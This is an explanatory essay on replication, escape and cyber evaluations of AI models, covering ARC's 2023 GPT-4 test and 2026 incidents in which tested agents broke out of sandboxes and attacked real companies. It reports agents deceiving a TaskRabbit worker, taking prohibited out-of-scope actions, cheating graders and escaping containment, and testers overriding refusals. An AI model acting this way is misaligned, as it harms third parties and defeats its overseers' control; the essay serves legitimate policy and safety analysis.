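# Restricting dangerous AI safety tests: replication and escape evaluations and the precedent they set

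## What replication and escape tests are, and how a test can do harm

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff, and sometimes outside specialists, test what the model can do. Most of these tests are harmless, such as having the model answer exam questions or repair software. A smaller group, called dangerous-capability tests, measures whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping to build a weapon or attacking a computer network. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests when deciding about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science.

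Some dangerous-capability tests require the model to perform the hazardous act, or a rehearsal of it, rather than just show that it knows how. A replication test measures whether a model can obtain computing resources and set up working copies of itself, or do the steps this needs. An escape test measures whether a model can get out of the environment in which the testers have confined it. A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, usually simulated ones. A model answering a chemistry questionnaire cannot reach anybody else's computer, but one with a command line, a goal and a few hours to work may find a way, as models in several tests did in 2026.

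### How a test runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To test it on practical tasks, testers turn it into an agent, a model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on the results. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe this loop in some detail in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and built their agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

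A small supporting program gives the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model may write out some reasoning before it names its next action, such as running a command, opening a web page or handing a subtask to another agent. The program carries out that action on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next action. This repeats until the agent returns an answer or gets hopelessly stuck. A person then marks the task as complete, partially complete or not complete, using criteria written for that task. The criteria could be generous. For example, an agent asked to list the ten most-read BBC stories of the day earned partial credit for any correct headline from the home page.

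The virtual machine serves as a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the model's actions take effect. Testers add limits on network traffic, monitoring and a way to shut everything down. Together these measures are called containment. In METR's early tests, much of the containment depended on a human overseer, who reviewed actions that would affect the outside world before allowing them and sometimes faked the result instead. In one task, the agent had to obtain a student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, but the overseer was still to divert any such email to a METR address and reply in the student's place.

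That method suits agents whose steps a person can follow. But when three US agencies published guidance in October 2026 on incidents during training and testing, they aimed it mainly at organisations running agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

The loop also makes these tests unlike ordinary software testing, because an agent that is failing a test changes its approach partway through, which a conventional program does not do. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes the test itself as an optimisation process in which the agent has an objective, can retry, and has no prescribed method. If the intended route fails, another service, another agent or the real internet may become useful for reaching the goal. The persistence that testers want to measure may therefore also lead the agent to try to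 get past the limits of the sandbox.

### Why testers take protections away

The public version of a model has safeguards: its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, may block others. Testers often run tests with reduced safeguards, meaning that they switch some of these off. METR's overseers overrode the model's refusals by hand. When the model wrote that it could not complete a task, they replaced the sentence with one saying that it would make a plan, and the model usually continued from there. In one run of the email task, it refused ten times, in roughly 6 per cent of its actions. OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale in 2026, when it ran an internal cyber evaluation without the classifiers that protect its public products. OpenAI (2026) explained in July that it did this to estimate the most its models could do.

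Testers do this because they want to know what the model could do, which is different from what its public version will do. Someone may persuade the public version to do things it normally refuses, or steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, and retrain it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those weights, so people can retrain it without stealing them.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a demonstrated ability as a lower bound on what a system can do. A failure is much weaker evidence that the system lacks an ability, since the testers may have asked badly. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. Testers therefore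 use elicitation, meaning prompts, tools or extra training that bring out the most a model can do. A test that skips it may reassure people for no good reason.

The model in the sandbox is less restrained than the one the public uses. In an August 2026 notice about tests that had gone wrong, OpenAI (2026) stressed that such configurations do not reflect ordinary use. That is a fair point about the risk to users, but it is less reassuring for anyone the test itself could affect.

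### Copying, escaping, attacking

Much of the debate about replication tests rests on METR's definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation". For Kinniment and colleagues, a system has this capability to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- make money, whether through freelance work or through crime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
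- recognise when a strategy is failing and take up another.

The concern behind the definition is that no short test can set an upper limit on what a system might achieve if it can multiply outside human control. An assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years of running time.

The METR researchers deliberately left escape off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative after the weights had been leaked or stolen. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "self-proliferation", which includes breaking out of the local environment. The difference matters to anyone who wants to restrict such tests, because a rule against "self-replication testing" would cover different experiments under each definition.

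A full replication test would give an agent its own weights and a connection to the real internet, then check for a second working copy somewhere else. METR instead tested parts of this process in twelve separate tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing an older open-weight model on a rented server, and making sure that the agent's own program would restart after an interruption. For most tasks, the testers supplied the accounts the agent needed. ARC Evals described its general procedure as carrying out each step if it is safe and legal, and simulating the result if the step could do real harm.

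The separate tasks were deliberately easier than full replication. An agent that fails most of them is very unlikely to be able to replicate, so testing them separately is quite informative while models are weak. But passing them does not show that an agent can replicate. An agent that can rent a server and install a model when given an account may still fail when it has to earn the money first, or when the provider closes the account. Once models pass the separate tasks, the full run, which is the hazardous one, begins to look like the only experiment that could settle whether they can replicate.

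Escape tests carry a containment risk because an agent succeeds by breaking through a barrier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, manages this risk by using two barriers. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark in which an agent tries to get out of an inner sandbox in 18 scenarios of varying difficulty. That sandbox sits inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out is still confined. This assumes that the model can't also escape the virtual machine, and testers have to check that assumption again with each stronger model.

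Cyber evaluations are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a piece of information in a simulated system and the agent proves that it got in by retrieving it. OpenAI describes an exercise that AISI began in July 2026, where agents had to break into three connected simulated environments. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

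A cyber evaluation can in effect become an escape test even if nobody running it planned one. The sandbox is itself a computer system with weaknesses, and the skills that defeat a simulated network can also work against the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's models got out of their isolated environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

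### How a test can do harm

The most obvious harm is an effect outside the test's boundary. It can fall on third parties, including what Lu describes as organisations that neither train, evaluate nor host the model. This can happen even when containment holds, because some tests involve contact with the outside world by design. The 2023 test of GPT-4, for example, included messages to a worker on a hiring site, and Shevlane and colleagues mention distress to such workers as one of the more ordinary risks. At the extreme, they warn, a badly managed test for self-proliferation could lead to actual self-proliferation.

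Stopping the agent may not stop the harm. The agent may have passed work to another agent or scheduled a task for later, and Lu points out that shutdown may not undo a change it has already made to somebody else's system.

The US guidance of October 2026 calls one class of these events "control incidents". The National Law Review quotes its definition, which covers occurrences in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator. Because the actions must be uninstructed, an agent that leaves AISI's inner sandbox on AISI's instructions has not caused a control incident. An agent does cause one if it leaves a sandbox because this looked like a quick way to finish a puzzle, even if the technical feat is the same.

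A test can also do harm when it goes to plan, by producing or spreading dangerous models and methods. Shevlane and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A published result may show that a form of attack is possible and so encourage others to invest in it. The tasks can become training material, and elicitation techniques can work just as well for a criminal with a similar model. Most seriously, testers may create a dangerous model in order to study it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, also treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as a shared interest, but says that methods for eliciting more of those capabilities may be too sensitive to share. AISI acted on a similar concern when it published only the escape scenarios that rest on known classes of weakness and kept a further set private.

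Two ideas in this debate come from biology. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The United States Government (2026) classes it as dangerous when it could have grave consequences for society and seeks, achieves or seriously risks an outcome such as a more transmissible pathogen. Biosafety levels are the four grades of laboratory containment for biological agents, and level 4 is the strictest.

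One idea concerns what researchers should create, and the other concerns where they should keep it. Shevlane and colleagues apply the gain-of-function comparison only to cases where making the dangerous model takes original research, not just a standard method. This limit seems right, because most dangerous-capability tests measure an ability the model already has, which is closer to examining a pathogen than to enhancing one. The comparison fits better as testers move from clever prompting towards retraining the model to elicit an ability.

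One test may also change which later tests seem acceptable, a harm that is slower and much harder to observe than the others. Shevlane and colleagues do not include it among their hazards. METR's 2023 agents browsed real websites but were far from able to replicate. If such a test passes without incident, the reason may be that the model was weak rather than that the precautions were strong. A laboratory that wrongly credits the precautions will reuse them with a stronger model, and will have a precedent to cite. An accident could equally make laboratories more cautious.

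### The question in dispute

Which of these tests, if any, should be off limits, and who should decide? Some people would ban the most dangerous ones. Others would run them because they think releasing untested models is worse. A third group would allow them under conditions that get stricter as models become more capable.

Who should decide whether to run a risky test is at least as awkward a question. After the failures of July 2026, OpenAI committed to reviewing how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. In such tests, then, the developer and the tester had been deciding between themselves what risk to accept, while the third parties who might be harmed had no say. ARC Evals held that if an AI carries a significant risk of global catastrophe, the company creating it cannot be the only one to decide whether to develop or release it. That statement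 was about models, but the same principle seems to apply to tests that carry a comparable risk.

In biology, the United States government has limited laboratories' power to decide for themselves whether to do dangerous research. It denies federal funding to dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. According to its policy, stopping such research at every American institution, regardless of funding, would require further legislation.

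## The 2023 replication test of GPT-4

The public dispute over these tests began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and disclosed that an outside research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had checked whether the model could replicate. ARC's evaluation team later became METR. ARC supervised the test much more closely than some readers concluded from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which described it in little more than a page. They thought ARC had given an unfamiliar model some money and an internet connection, then waited to see whether it would spread. However, the test was less isolated than one defender suggested.

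METR, then still part of ARC, published a fuller account later the same week, on 17 March, in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023).

### What ARC did

ARC told the model that it was running on a cloud server, a rented computer in a data centre. It could run code there, use a web browser, write out its reasoning and give tasks to new copies of itself. ARC also gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. A test of ability has to give the model something to attempt, though this goal sounds reckless out of context. Because ARC assigned the goal, the test could not show whether GPT-4 would ever seek power without being told to.

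ARC first asked the model to write plans. Some covered the whole task and others only part of it, such as getting money or copying the model to new servers. The researchers judged whether each plan could plausibly succeed.

They then tested whether the model could carry out the separate tasks that such plans required. One was to rent and set up a new server with the money in a cryptocurrency wallet. OpenAI's report lists several more:

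- phishing, meaning an attempt to deceive a particular person into giving up login details;
- installing an open-source language model on a new server;
- hiding the model's traces on the server it was using;
- getting people to do simple jobs through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs.

A researcher took the model through each task one step at a time, running its commands on a real cloud server. The commands had real effects, but the researcher could intervene before anything unsafe happened.

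The team had no good way to connect the model to the web, so when the model wrote an instruction to click on something, a researcher clicked on it. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Beth Barnes said her team did not expect this to affect its conclusions much, because other people were already building browsing tools. OpenAI's models had such tools by the time of the interview in June.

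The researchers also helped the model. Sometimes it generated several options and a researcher chose the most promising one. At other times they corrected a specific kind of mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model would then succeed or whether its reasoning had a deeper fault. Barnes described some of this as a set of hacks. ARC could not retrain the model, so it manually fixed the problems it thought retraining would remove.

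ARC took much the same precautions as in its later tests when a step could hurt somebody. The phishing targets were either people who had agreed to take part, such as a friend who shared an email address, or ARC employees playing a role. For some illegal or dangerous steps, such as obtaining someone's identity, the researchers told the model it had succeeded and then watched whether its next steps were sensible.

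### The TaskRabbit worker

In the best-known episode, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker, who did not know about the test, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. A researcher had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote, where the worker could not see, that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

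On 15 March, The Washington Times (2023) reported that GPT-4 appeared to have tricked someone into doing what it wanted. OpenAI's report invites that impression because it lists what the model did in the exchange and leaves out the researcher. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly, gives a less dramatic version, in which the researchers suggested hiring a worker and supplied the TaskRabbit account. One of them passed the messages along and nudged the model's reasoning when it stalled, but the model chose the false excuse.

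As a precaution, the ARC researcher who pasted the model's messages into the chat would have taken over if the messages seemed likely to give the worker a negative or frustrating experience. This might have stopped abuse or an upsetting request, but it did not stop the deception, because the researcher sent the false answer on. The harm was slight, but critics could fairly complain that it fell on a third party who had not agreed to be part of an experiment. In August, *ARC Evals new report* (2023) remarked that the excerpt had received more attention than the team anticipated.

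### What the result was worth

OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI more cautiously described the model as "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own.

Phishing shows what "ineffective" meant. According to Barnes, GPT-4 could describe a phishing campaign in some detail, but it approached the subject as a blog post warning potential victims would. It would send an email linking to a website it had not yet built. Dharna and colleagues add that the model often made things up and that its complex plans failed as it carried them out. Barnes was more impressed by how quickly it grasped its own situation, in which a program on one server sent requests to a model on another. She later found this arrangement quite confusing to explain to people.

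The researchers' help makes these failures more informative, because a model that still fails after someone has corrected its mistakes is unlikely to succeed alone. But ARC was working under two restrictions that could have hidden some of the model's abilities. One was that it could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning can remove a repeated mistake or a habit of claiming to be unable to do something.

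ARC also never had access to the final model. The version that OpenAI released could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and the company acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. In the report it published with the model, OpenAI added that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge it reliably.

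The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this sequence in *AI #4* (2023), arguing that a developer defeats much of the purpose of checking a model's capabilities if it then improves the model and releases it without checking again. He was still very happy that the test took place, and saw it as a rehearsal that would have been nowhere near sufficient if GPT-4 had been dangerous. He also relayed John Wentworth's point that developers should hold back a model that can almost function on its own, because waiting for a complete demonstration leaves no margin.

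Later work supported the worry about the final version, though the results were not alarming. When the team compared the two versions in August, the released GPT-4 completed three tasks that the early one had not. But Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents could complete only the easiest of their twelve tasks.

There was also no agreement on what would follow from a bad result. ARC said it expected laboratories to secure and contain a model at once if it had these capabilities. But *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that the team should not be considered to have audited GPT-4. The team had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the laboratories, and nobody had formally expected those findings to inform the decision to release. This weakens the case for the test as a safeguard on that release, because a test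 is easier to justify if somebody has to act on the result, and in 2023 any action depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

### What readers believed ARC had done

Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI. The technology news site Ars Technica also covered it that March, in an article titled "OpenAI checked to see whether GPT-4 could take over the world".

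The sentences that did the most damage on LessWrong were in a footnote to OpenAI's report. According to the footnote, ARC had combined GPT-4 with a simple program that let the model run code, reason in steps and "delegate to copies of itself". ARC had then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money, "would be able" to earn more, set up copies of itself and become harder to disrupt. A user called Dyingwithdignity1 took this to mean that ARC had let the model try to replicate on another server, and called the experiment "borderline suicidal".

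A defender replied that this was a plain factual error, because ARC had never let the model try. The misreading is understandable. Investigating whether a program "would be able" to copy itself might mean letting it loose, or it might mean judging its plans and testing the steps separately, which is how ARC described its work. The footnote also uses "copies" in two senses. A copy that takes over a subtask is only a fresh session with the same model, whereas setting up copies elsewhere would be replication. Some readers also thought that "in the wild", a phrase OpenAI used in stating the result, described where the test had happened, when it referred to the situation ARC wanted to draw conclusions about.

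OpenAI could have prevented most of this by including one sentence about the researcher who relayed the model's responses to the server. Before ARC published its account, one forum user had to work out from a job advertisement that a person seemed to be copying each response by hand.

The set-up also limited what GPT-4 could have copied. ARC did not have the model's weights, which were on a different server. ARC's own server held only the supporting program that sent requests to the model. A successful copy from ARC's server would therefore have duplicated only the program, which would still have needed access to OpenAI's model. One task required GPT-4 to install a language model, but this was a separate, open-source one.

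Even so, the defender's denial may be slightly too simple. In her June interview, Barnes gave an example of the tasks her team set, which was to take a credit card and set up a server running "a copy of yourself". She said the team would prompt the model to do this and watch how it failed. She was describing the general method and did not say that GPT-4 had received that exact task. If it did, a researcher would have been stepping through it with the model. The main difference between such an exercise and a real attempt at replication is the person supervising it, so how much the difference matters depends largely on how far one trusts that person to notice trouble.

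*AI #4* also mistakenly credited ARC with an experiment in which GPT-4 used several tools to find chemicals it could buy. OpenAI's report attributes that experiment to a different tester.

The critics were right about some important facts. ARC used cloud servers and real websites for the test, not an air-gapped machine (one physically cut off from every network), and it involved a person who did not know what was going on.

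### An airport or a level 4 laboratory

Dyingwithdignity1 asked whether the safe way to test if a newly discovered strain of Ebola could cause a pandemic would be to spray it around an airport baggage check and wait, or to study it in a biosafety level 4 laboratory.

The defender answered that ARC's test was the equivalent of a level 4 laboratory. The critic found this impossible to believe, given the cloud servers and the uninformed humans. The defender then explained that the claim was relative, since ARC's precautions were far stronger than those around GPT-4 before and after the test. In the defender's analogy, sending the model to ARC was like moving a virus from a wet market to a level 4 laboratory.

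Neither comparison fits well. Spraying a virus in an airport exposes everyone there directly, whereas ARC's researchers saw each message and could stop it. A level 4 laboratory has to meet a fixed standard, however carelessly people handle the same virus elsewhere, and it doesn't send samples to the public. In a closer comparison from another commenter, researchers plan to put a virus in the tacos at their taco stand, and first give it to a second group to find out whether it is dangerous. This reflects that OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 anyway. The critic replied that the second group seemed to have passed the virus to another taco stand and watched to see whether everyone died.

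The dispute was about whether a human overseer can contain a capable model, which risk the test should be compared with, and what the test would encourage others to do later.

Dyingwithdignity1 doubted that a person overseeing the test would recognise a dangerous system's instructions as dangerous. Another reader asked what would happen if the model wrote code in a programming language the researcher did not know. The defender answered that a model clever enough to manipulate ARC's staff would already have escaped, because it had been talking for longer to thousands of less cautious people, including some at OpenAI with access to the weights. This is a good answer for GPT-4, but it relies on how many people had already used the model, so it would not work for a model that only its testers have used. It also gives no reason to think that the overseer would have caught anything.

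Defenders of the test compared its risk with that of GPT-4's release, which was due within weeks and which they thought was much more dangerous. The critic agreed that GPT-4 would soon be online anyway and did not think it was actually dangerous. Barnes, too, would worry less about an experiment that was not very dangerous compared with what everyone else was doing with the model. But she accepted that her team might sometimes be the main people training a model to behave badly. In those cases, the team would look for a harmless substitute, such as training a model to make snide remarks in its hidden reasoning and then testing whether the usual safety training removed the habit. ARC was also forming a safety oversight board that the team would have to persuade before running an experiment, partly in case enthusiasm had clouded the team's judgement.

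The critic and the defender disagreed most sharply about later tests, because the critic mainly feared that someone would run the same procedure on a far more capable successor. The critic called the test a terrible precedent, but the defender called it a great one because the alternative at the time was to release models without testing for replication.

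## The case for restricting the most dangerous tests

By the summer of 2026, laboratories were testing far more capable successors to GPT-4, the kind its critic had worried about, and agents in several tests had broken into the systems of real companies. People who want to restrict such tests can now cite these break-ins instead of relying on an analogy with Ebola. Most of them would still allow questionnaires and ordinary practical tasks. They object to a small group of experiments in which a capable agent could cause harm outside the laboratory, mainly full replication tests, escape tests and the more realistic cyber evaluations.

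### Why the informative run is the risky one

A full replication test does no damage if the model fails, but if the model succeeds, a working copy of it exists somewhere new, and the testers have caused the event whose likelihood they wanted to estimate. The same is true of an escape test. Supporters of restriction conclude that these tests are most dangerous when the model has the ability being tested.

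Let p be the testers' estimate, before the run, of the chance that the model can complete the whole task. The expected harm is p, multiplied by the chance that a success gets past whatever containment remains, multiplied by the damage it would then do. This harm rises steadily with p, but the amount the testers can expect to learn is greatest when p is about one half and close to zero when they are nearly certain either way. At 1 per cent, the run is fairly safe, but the model will almost certainly fail, as expected. At 50 per cent, the run would resolve real uncertainty about what the model can do, but with an even chance that the model replicates. At 99 per cent, the expected harm is about twice what it is at 50 per cent, and the testers would learn almost nothing.

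The risk is highest when the result is nearly certain, so the usual statement of the argument is slightly wrong. Correcting it strengthens the case for restriction, because a full run might be worth its risk only in the middle of the range, where the result is uncertain but the risk is already substantial.

The argument for restricting these tests is weakest on the risk that a model that succeeds will also get past the remaining containment, because testers can reduce that risk. AISI puts its inner sandbox inside a hardened virtual machine, and a replication test could have the model copy itself to a second computer on a closed network. The argument applies fully only when a model must actually escape or replicate outside containment to pass the test.

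In OpenAI's accident of July 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face both revealed what the models could do and caused harm. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the break-in implied that capabilities its models had shown in simulated exercises also applied in the real world. That was important to learn, but much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to this ability. If that is right, the probability that the models had the ability was already high, and the demonstration added little. The accident illustrates the case for restriction but is not an exact example, because OpenAI had not set out to test whether its models could escape.

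### Containing a model of unknown ability

Testers have to choose the containment for a new model before they run the test that would show how strong the containment needs to be, whereas biologists usually know roughly what an organism can do before they choose a biosafety level for it. Testers can extrapolate from the previous model, but the test is only worth running because that extrapolation might be wrong.

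In the Bloomberg Opinion column *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard to contain*, Parmy Olson compared a model in a sandbox to a prisoner who specialises in picking locks. She concluded that OpenAI probably should not build systems with advanced cyber capabilities if it cannot contain them properly.

The number of runs makes this harder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that testers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested on its cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs.

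Even a very reliable sandbox can fail over many runs. If an agent escapes once in every 50,000 runs on average, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 141,000 runs is about 94 per cent. Anthropic searched slightly more runs than that for past accidents and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (*Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*, 2026). Those runs were not independent, because a partner had mistakenly left its test environment online, but this is hardly reassuring, since one such mistake can expose a whole batch of runs at once.

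Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of existential risk from AI, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. He may well be right, and that would be a reason to make a restriction temporary, since engineers can fix such failures. But identifying the cause doesn't protect outsiders until the failures are fixed.

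### Other people's systems

Security professionals hired to break into computer systems first get the owner's permission and agree on which systems they may attack. Simon Blanchette applied this rule to the Hugging Face break-in in a newspaper commentary. OpenAI could authorise an attack on its own network but not on Hugging Face's. A human tester knows not to go beyond the agreed targets, but an AI agent may treat that limit as one more obstacle. The office of Rep. Lieu of California observed in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that the same acts would be a felony if a human committed them.

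Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration afterwards, but that does not mean Hugging Face had consented to the intrusion. The company was also unusually able to protect itself. Its staff detected the intrusion and worked out what had happened, while a small business, as Blanchette noted, might not have had the tools to notice.

The consent argument goes too far if it forbids every risk to strangers. Drivers and chemical plants impose such risks daily without asking each neighbour for permission. Societies accept these risks when the activity is useful, the operator takes proper care, and someone other than the operator sets the rules. The complaint against these tests is that, in 2026, developers largely set their own rules and some did not take proper care.

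California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a version of this argument in court when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the July attack as "entirely foreseeable" because, the state alleges, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state also argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to outsiders outweighs any benefit to society, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

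Bonta sought to restrict testing rather than end it. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that his suit would force OpenAI to monitor its tests and run them in secure environments.

### A model nobody was going to release

A model being tested is more dangerous than the released version because testers reduce its safeguards and elicit its capabilities. People who defend dangerous tests usually compare them with releasing an untested model, which assumes that the tested and released models are much the same.

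One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Without the test, no member of the public would ever have encountered it. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. Defenders of such tests can correctly answer that prototypes show what next year's products will be able to do, but forecasts of that kind can often wait until containment is better.

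Researchers can also create a more dangerous model without exposing anyone to it. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations, and to satisfy a grader it would give advice on making bioweapons. A second language model simulated the result of every action, so none of the attacks affected a real computer. This suggests that rules should restrict what the model can reach, at least for experiments in which simulated results are good enough.

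### What a restriction could forbid

The simplest restriction is an outright ban on replication and escape tests. The closest proposal with prominent support is the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, reported that it listed self-replication without human intervention among its examples of what international rules might prohibit. However, the signatories wanted verifiable limits on what AI systems do rather than on tests, and verifying that a model cannot replicate may well require a replication test. A complete ban would also, perversely, stop testers from checking their own sandboxes. Anthropic now asks its partners to have each model try to escape before a cyber evaluation begins, and to run this check offline, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

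A narrower rule could forbid only end-to-end tests, leaving testers free to examine each step separately as METR did in 2023, or it could forbid only tests that connect to the internet. The best-known appeal of 2026 took the second approach. On 13 October, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published an open letter about models with cyber capabilities, with 463 signatures from 34 countries according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The signatories wanted organisations that develop, deploy or test such models to air-gap them "initially", as the default. They also proposed an international body to record containment failures and set standards for later giving models more access.

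The wording of such a rule matters, because a ban on tests that deliberately connect an agent to the internet would have covered only one of these three cases. In an AISI test that went wrong, the testers had given the agent internet access on purpose. Anthropic's partner had done so by mistake, and OpenAI had provided no direct access. Olson thought that a physical air gap would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face, but acknowledged that air gaps are expensive, slow researchers down and may make it harder to see how a model would behave in the real world.

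Open-weight models are a problem for all these rules, because anyone who downloads one can run any test on it. Bengio warned in April that users can strip out such models' safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI staff expect attackers to use powerful open models that no leading laboratory can contain, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This objection seems to badly weaken the case for banning tests on models that are already public, because a ban would deprive careful researchers of results that criminals could still get. The objection is much weaker against a rule for unreleased models, which only their developers and chosen partners can run. These include the most capable models, whose abilities are least understood. Such a rule would gain time until similar open models appeared, and it would have to apply to open-weight developers before they published the weights.

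A moratorium would stop the tests until somebody showed that containment worked. Anthropic tried a voluntary one in the summer of 2026, when it paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. During the pause, it added a system that blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen and moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation. It had resumed both sets of evaluations by 31 August. OpenAI staff said in August that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

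Each company decides when to end its own pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". A binding moratorium would need an outside judge and a standard of proof. It would also need an exemption for containment tests, because the best evidence that a sandbox can hold a strong model is that one has tried to escape and failed.

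*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a much broader restriction, a worldwide halt to developing and deploying frontier AI until there is justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk. This might take decades. The tests would be largely unnecessary during the halt because there would be no new frontier models.

A capability ceiling would stop testing once a model reached a set level of ability. OpenAI already has a similar rule for development. Its policy is to halt further development of a model at its "critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, 2026). One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A ceiling for tests would have to be lower, so that simpler tasks could show that a model was close before anyone tried the full test. But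 a company decides for itself whether its model has reached the threshold, and some safety experts suspected that OpenAI's models had already passed the critical level.

Any of these rules might also bind only people who were already careful. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures, but it was voluntary and had no formal enforcement. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* dismissed such promises as "words in the wind" as long as competition drives the industry. A national law would do better, but would not reach a developer such as China's Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model also got past the limits of a test environment. A poorly designed rule can even exclude expert testers. Until October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving AISI, one of the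 leading outside testers, early access to their models.

Enforcement after the fact also tends to fall harder on companies that keep good records. California's complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, a figure that OpenAI itself gave the attorney general's office. A company with poorer records would have had less to hand over. This is a good argument for making reports compulsory, as the October letter proposed, but a weak one against restriction in general. Laws against dumping waste also bind honest firms first, and regulators usually deal with that by inspecting firms.

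### Assuming the model can do it

An alternative to the hazardous run is to assume that the model has the dangerous ability and require safeguards appropriate to that ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that arguments for a system's safety often rest on the premise that a model which fails to show an ability probably cannot cause harm with it. A developer that assumes the model has the ability no longer needs this premise.

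Anthropic did something close to this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but its policy required the stronger protections whenever it had not shown that a model was far enough below the threshold.

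The protections included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related information, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One control limited the rate at which data could leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are very large, this limit would make them slow to copy and a thief easier to catch. It should also slow down a model trying to copy itself, so it is a plausible safeguard to require if a model is assumed to be able to replicate.

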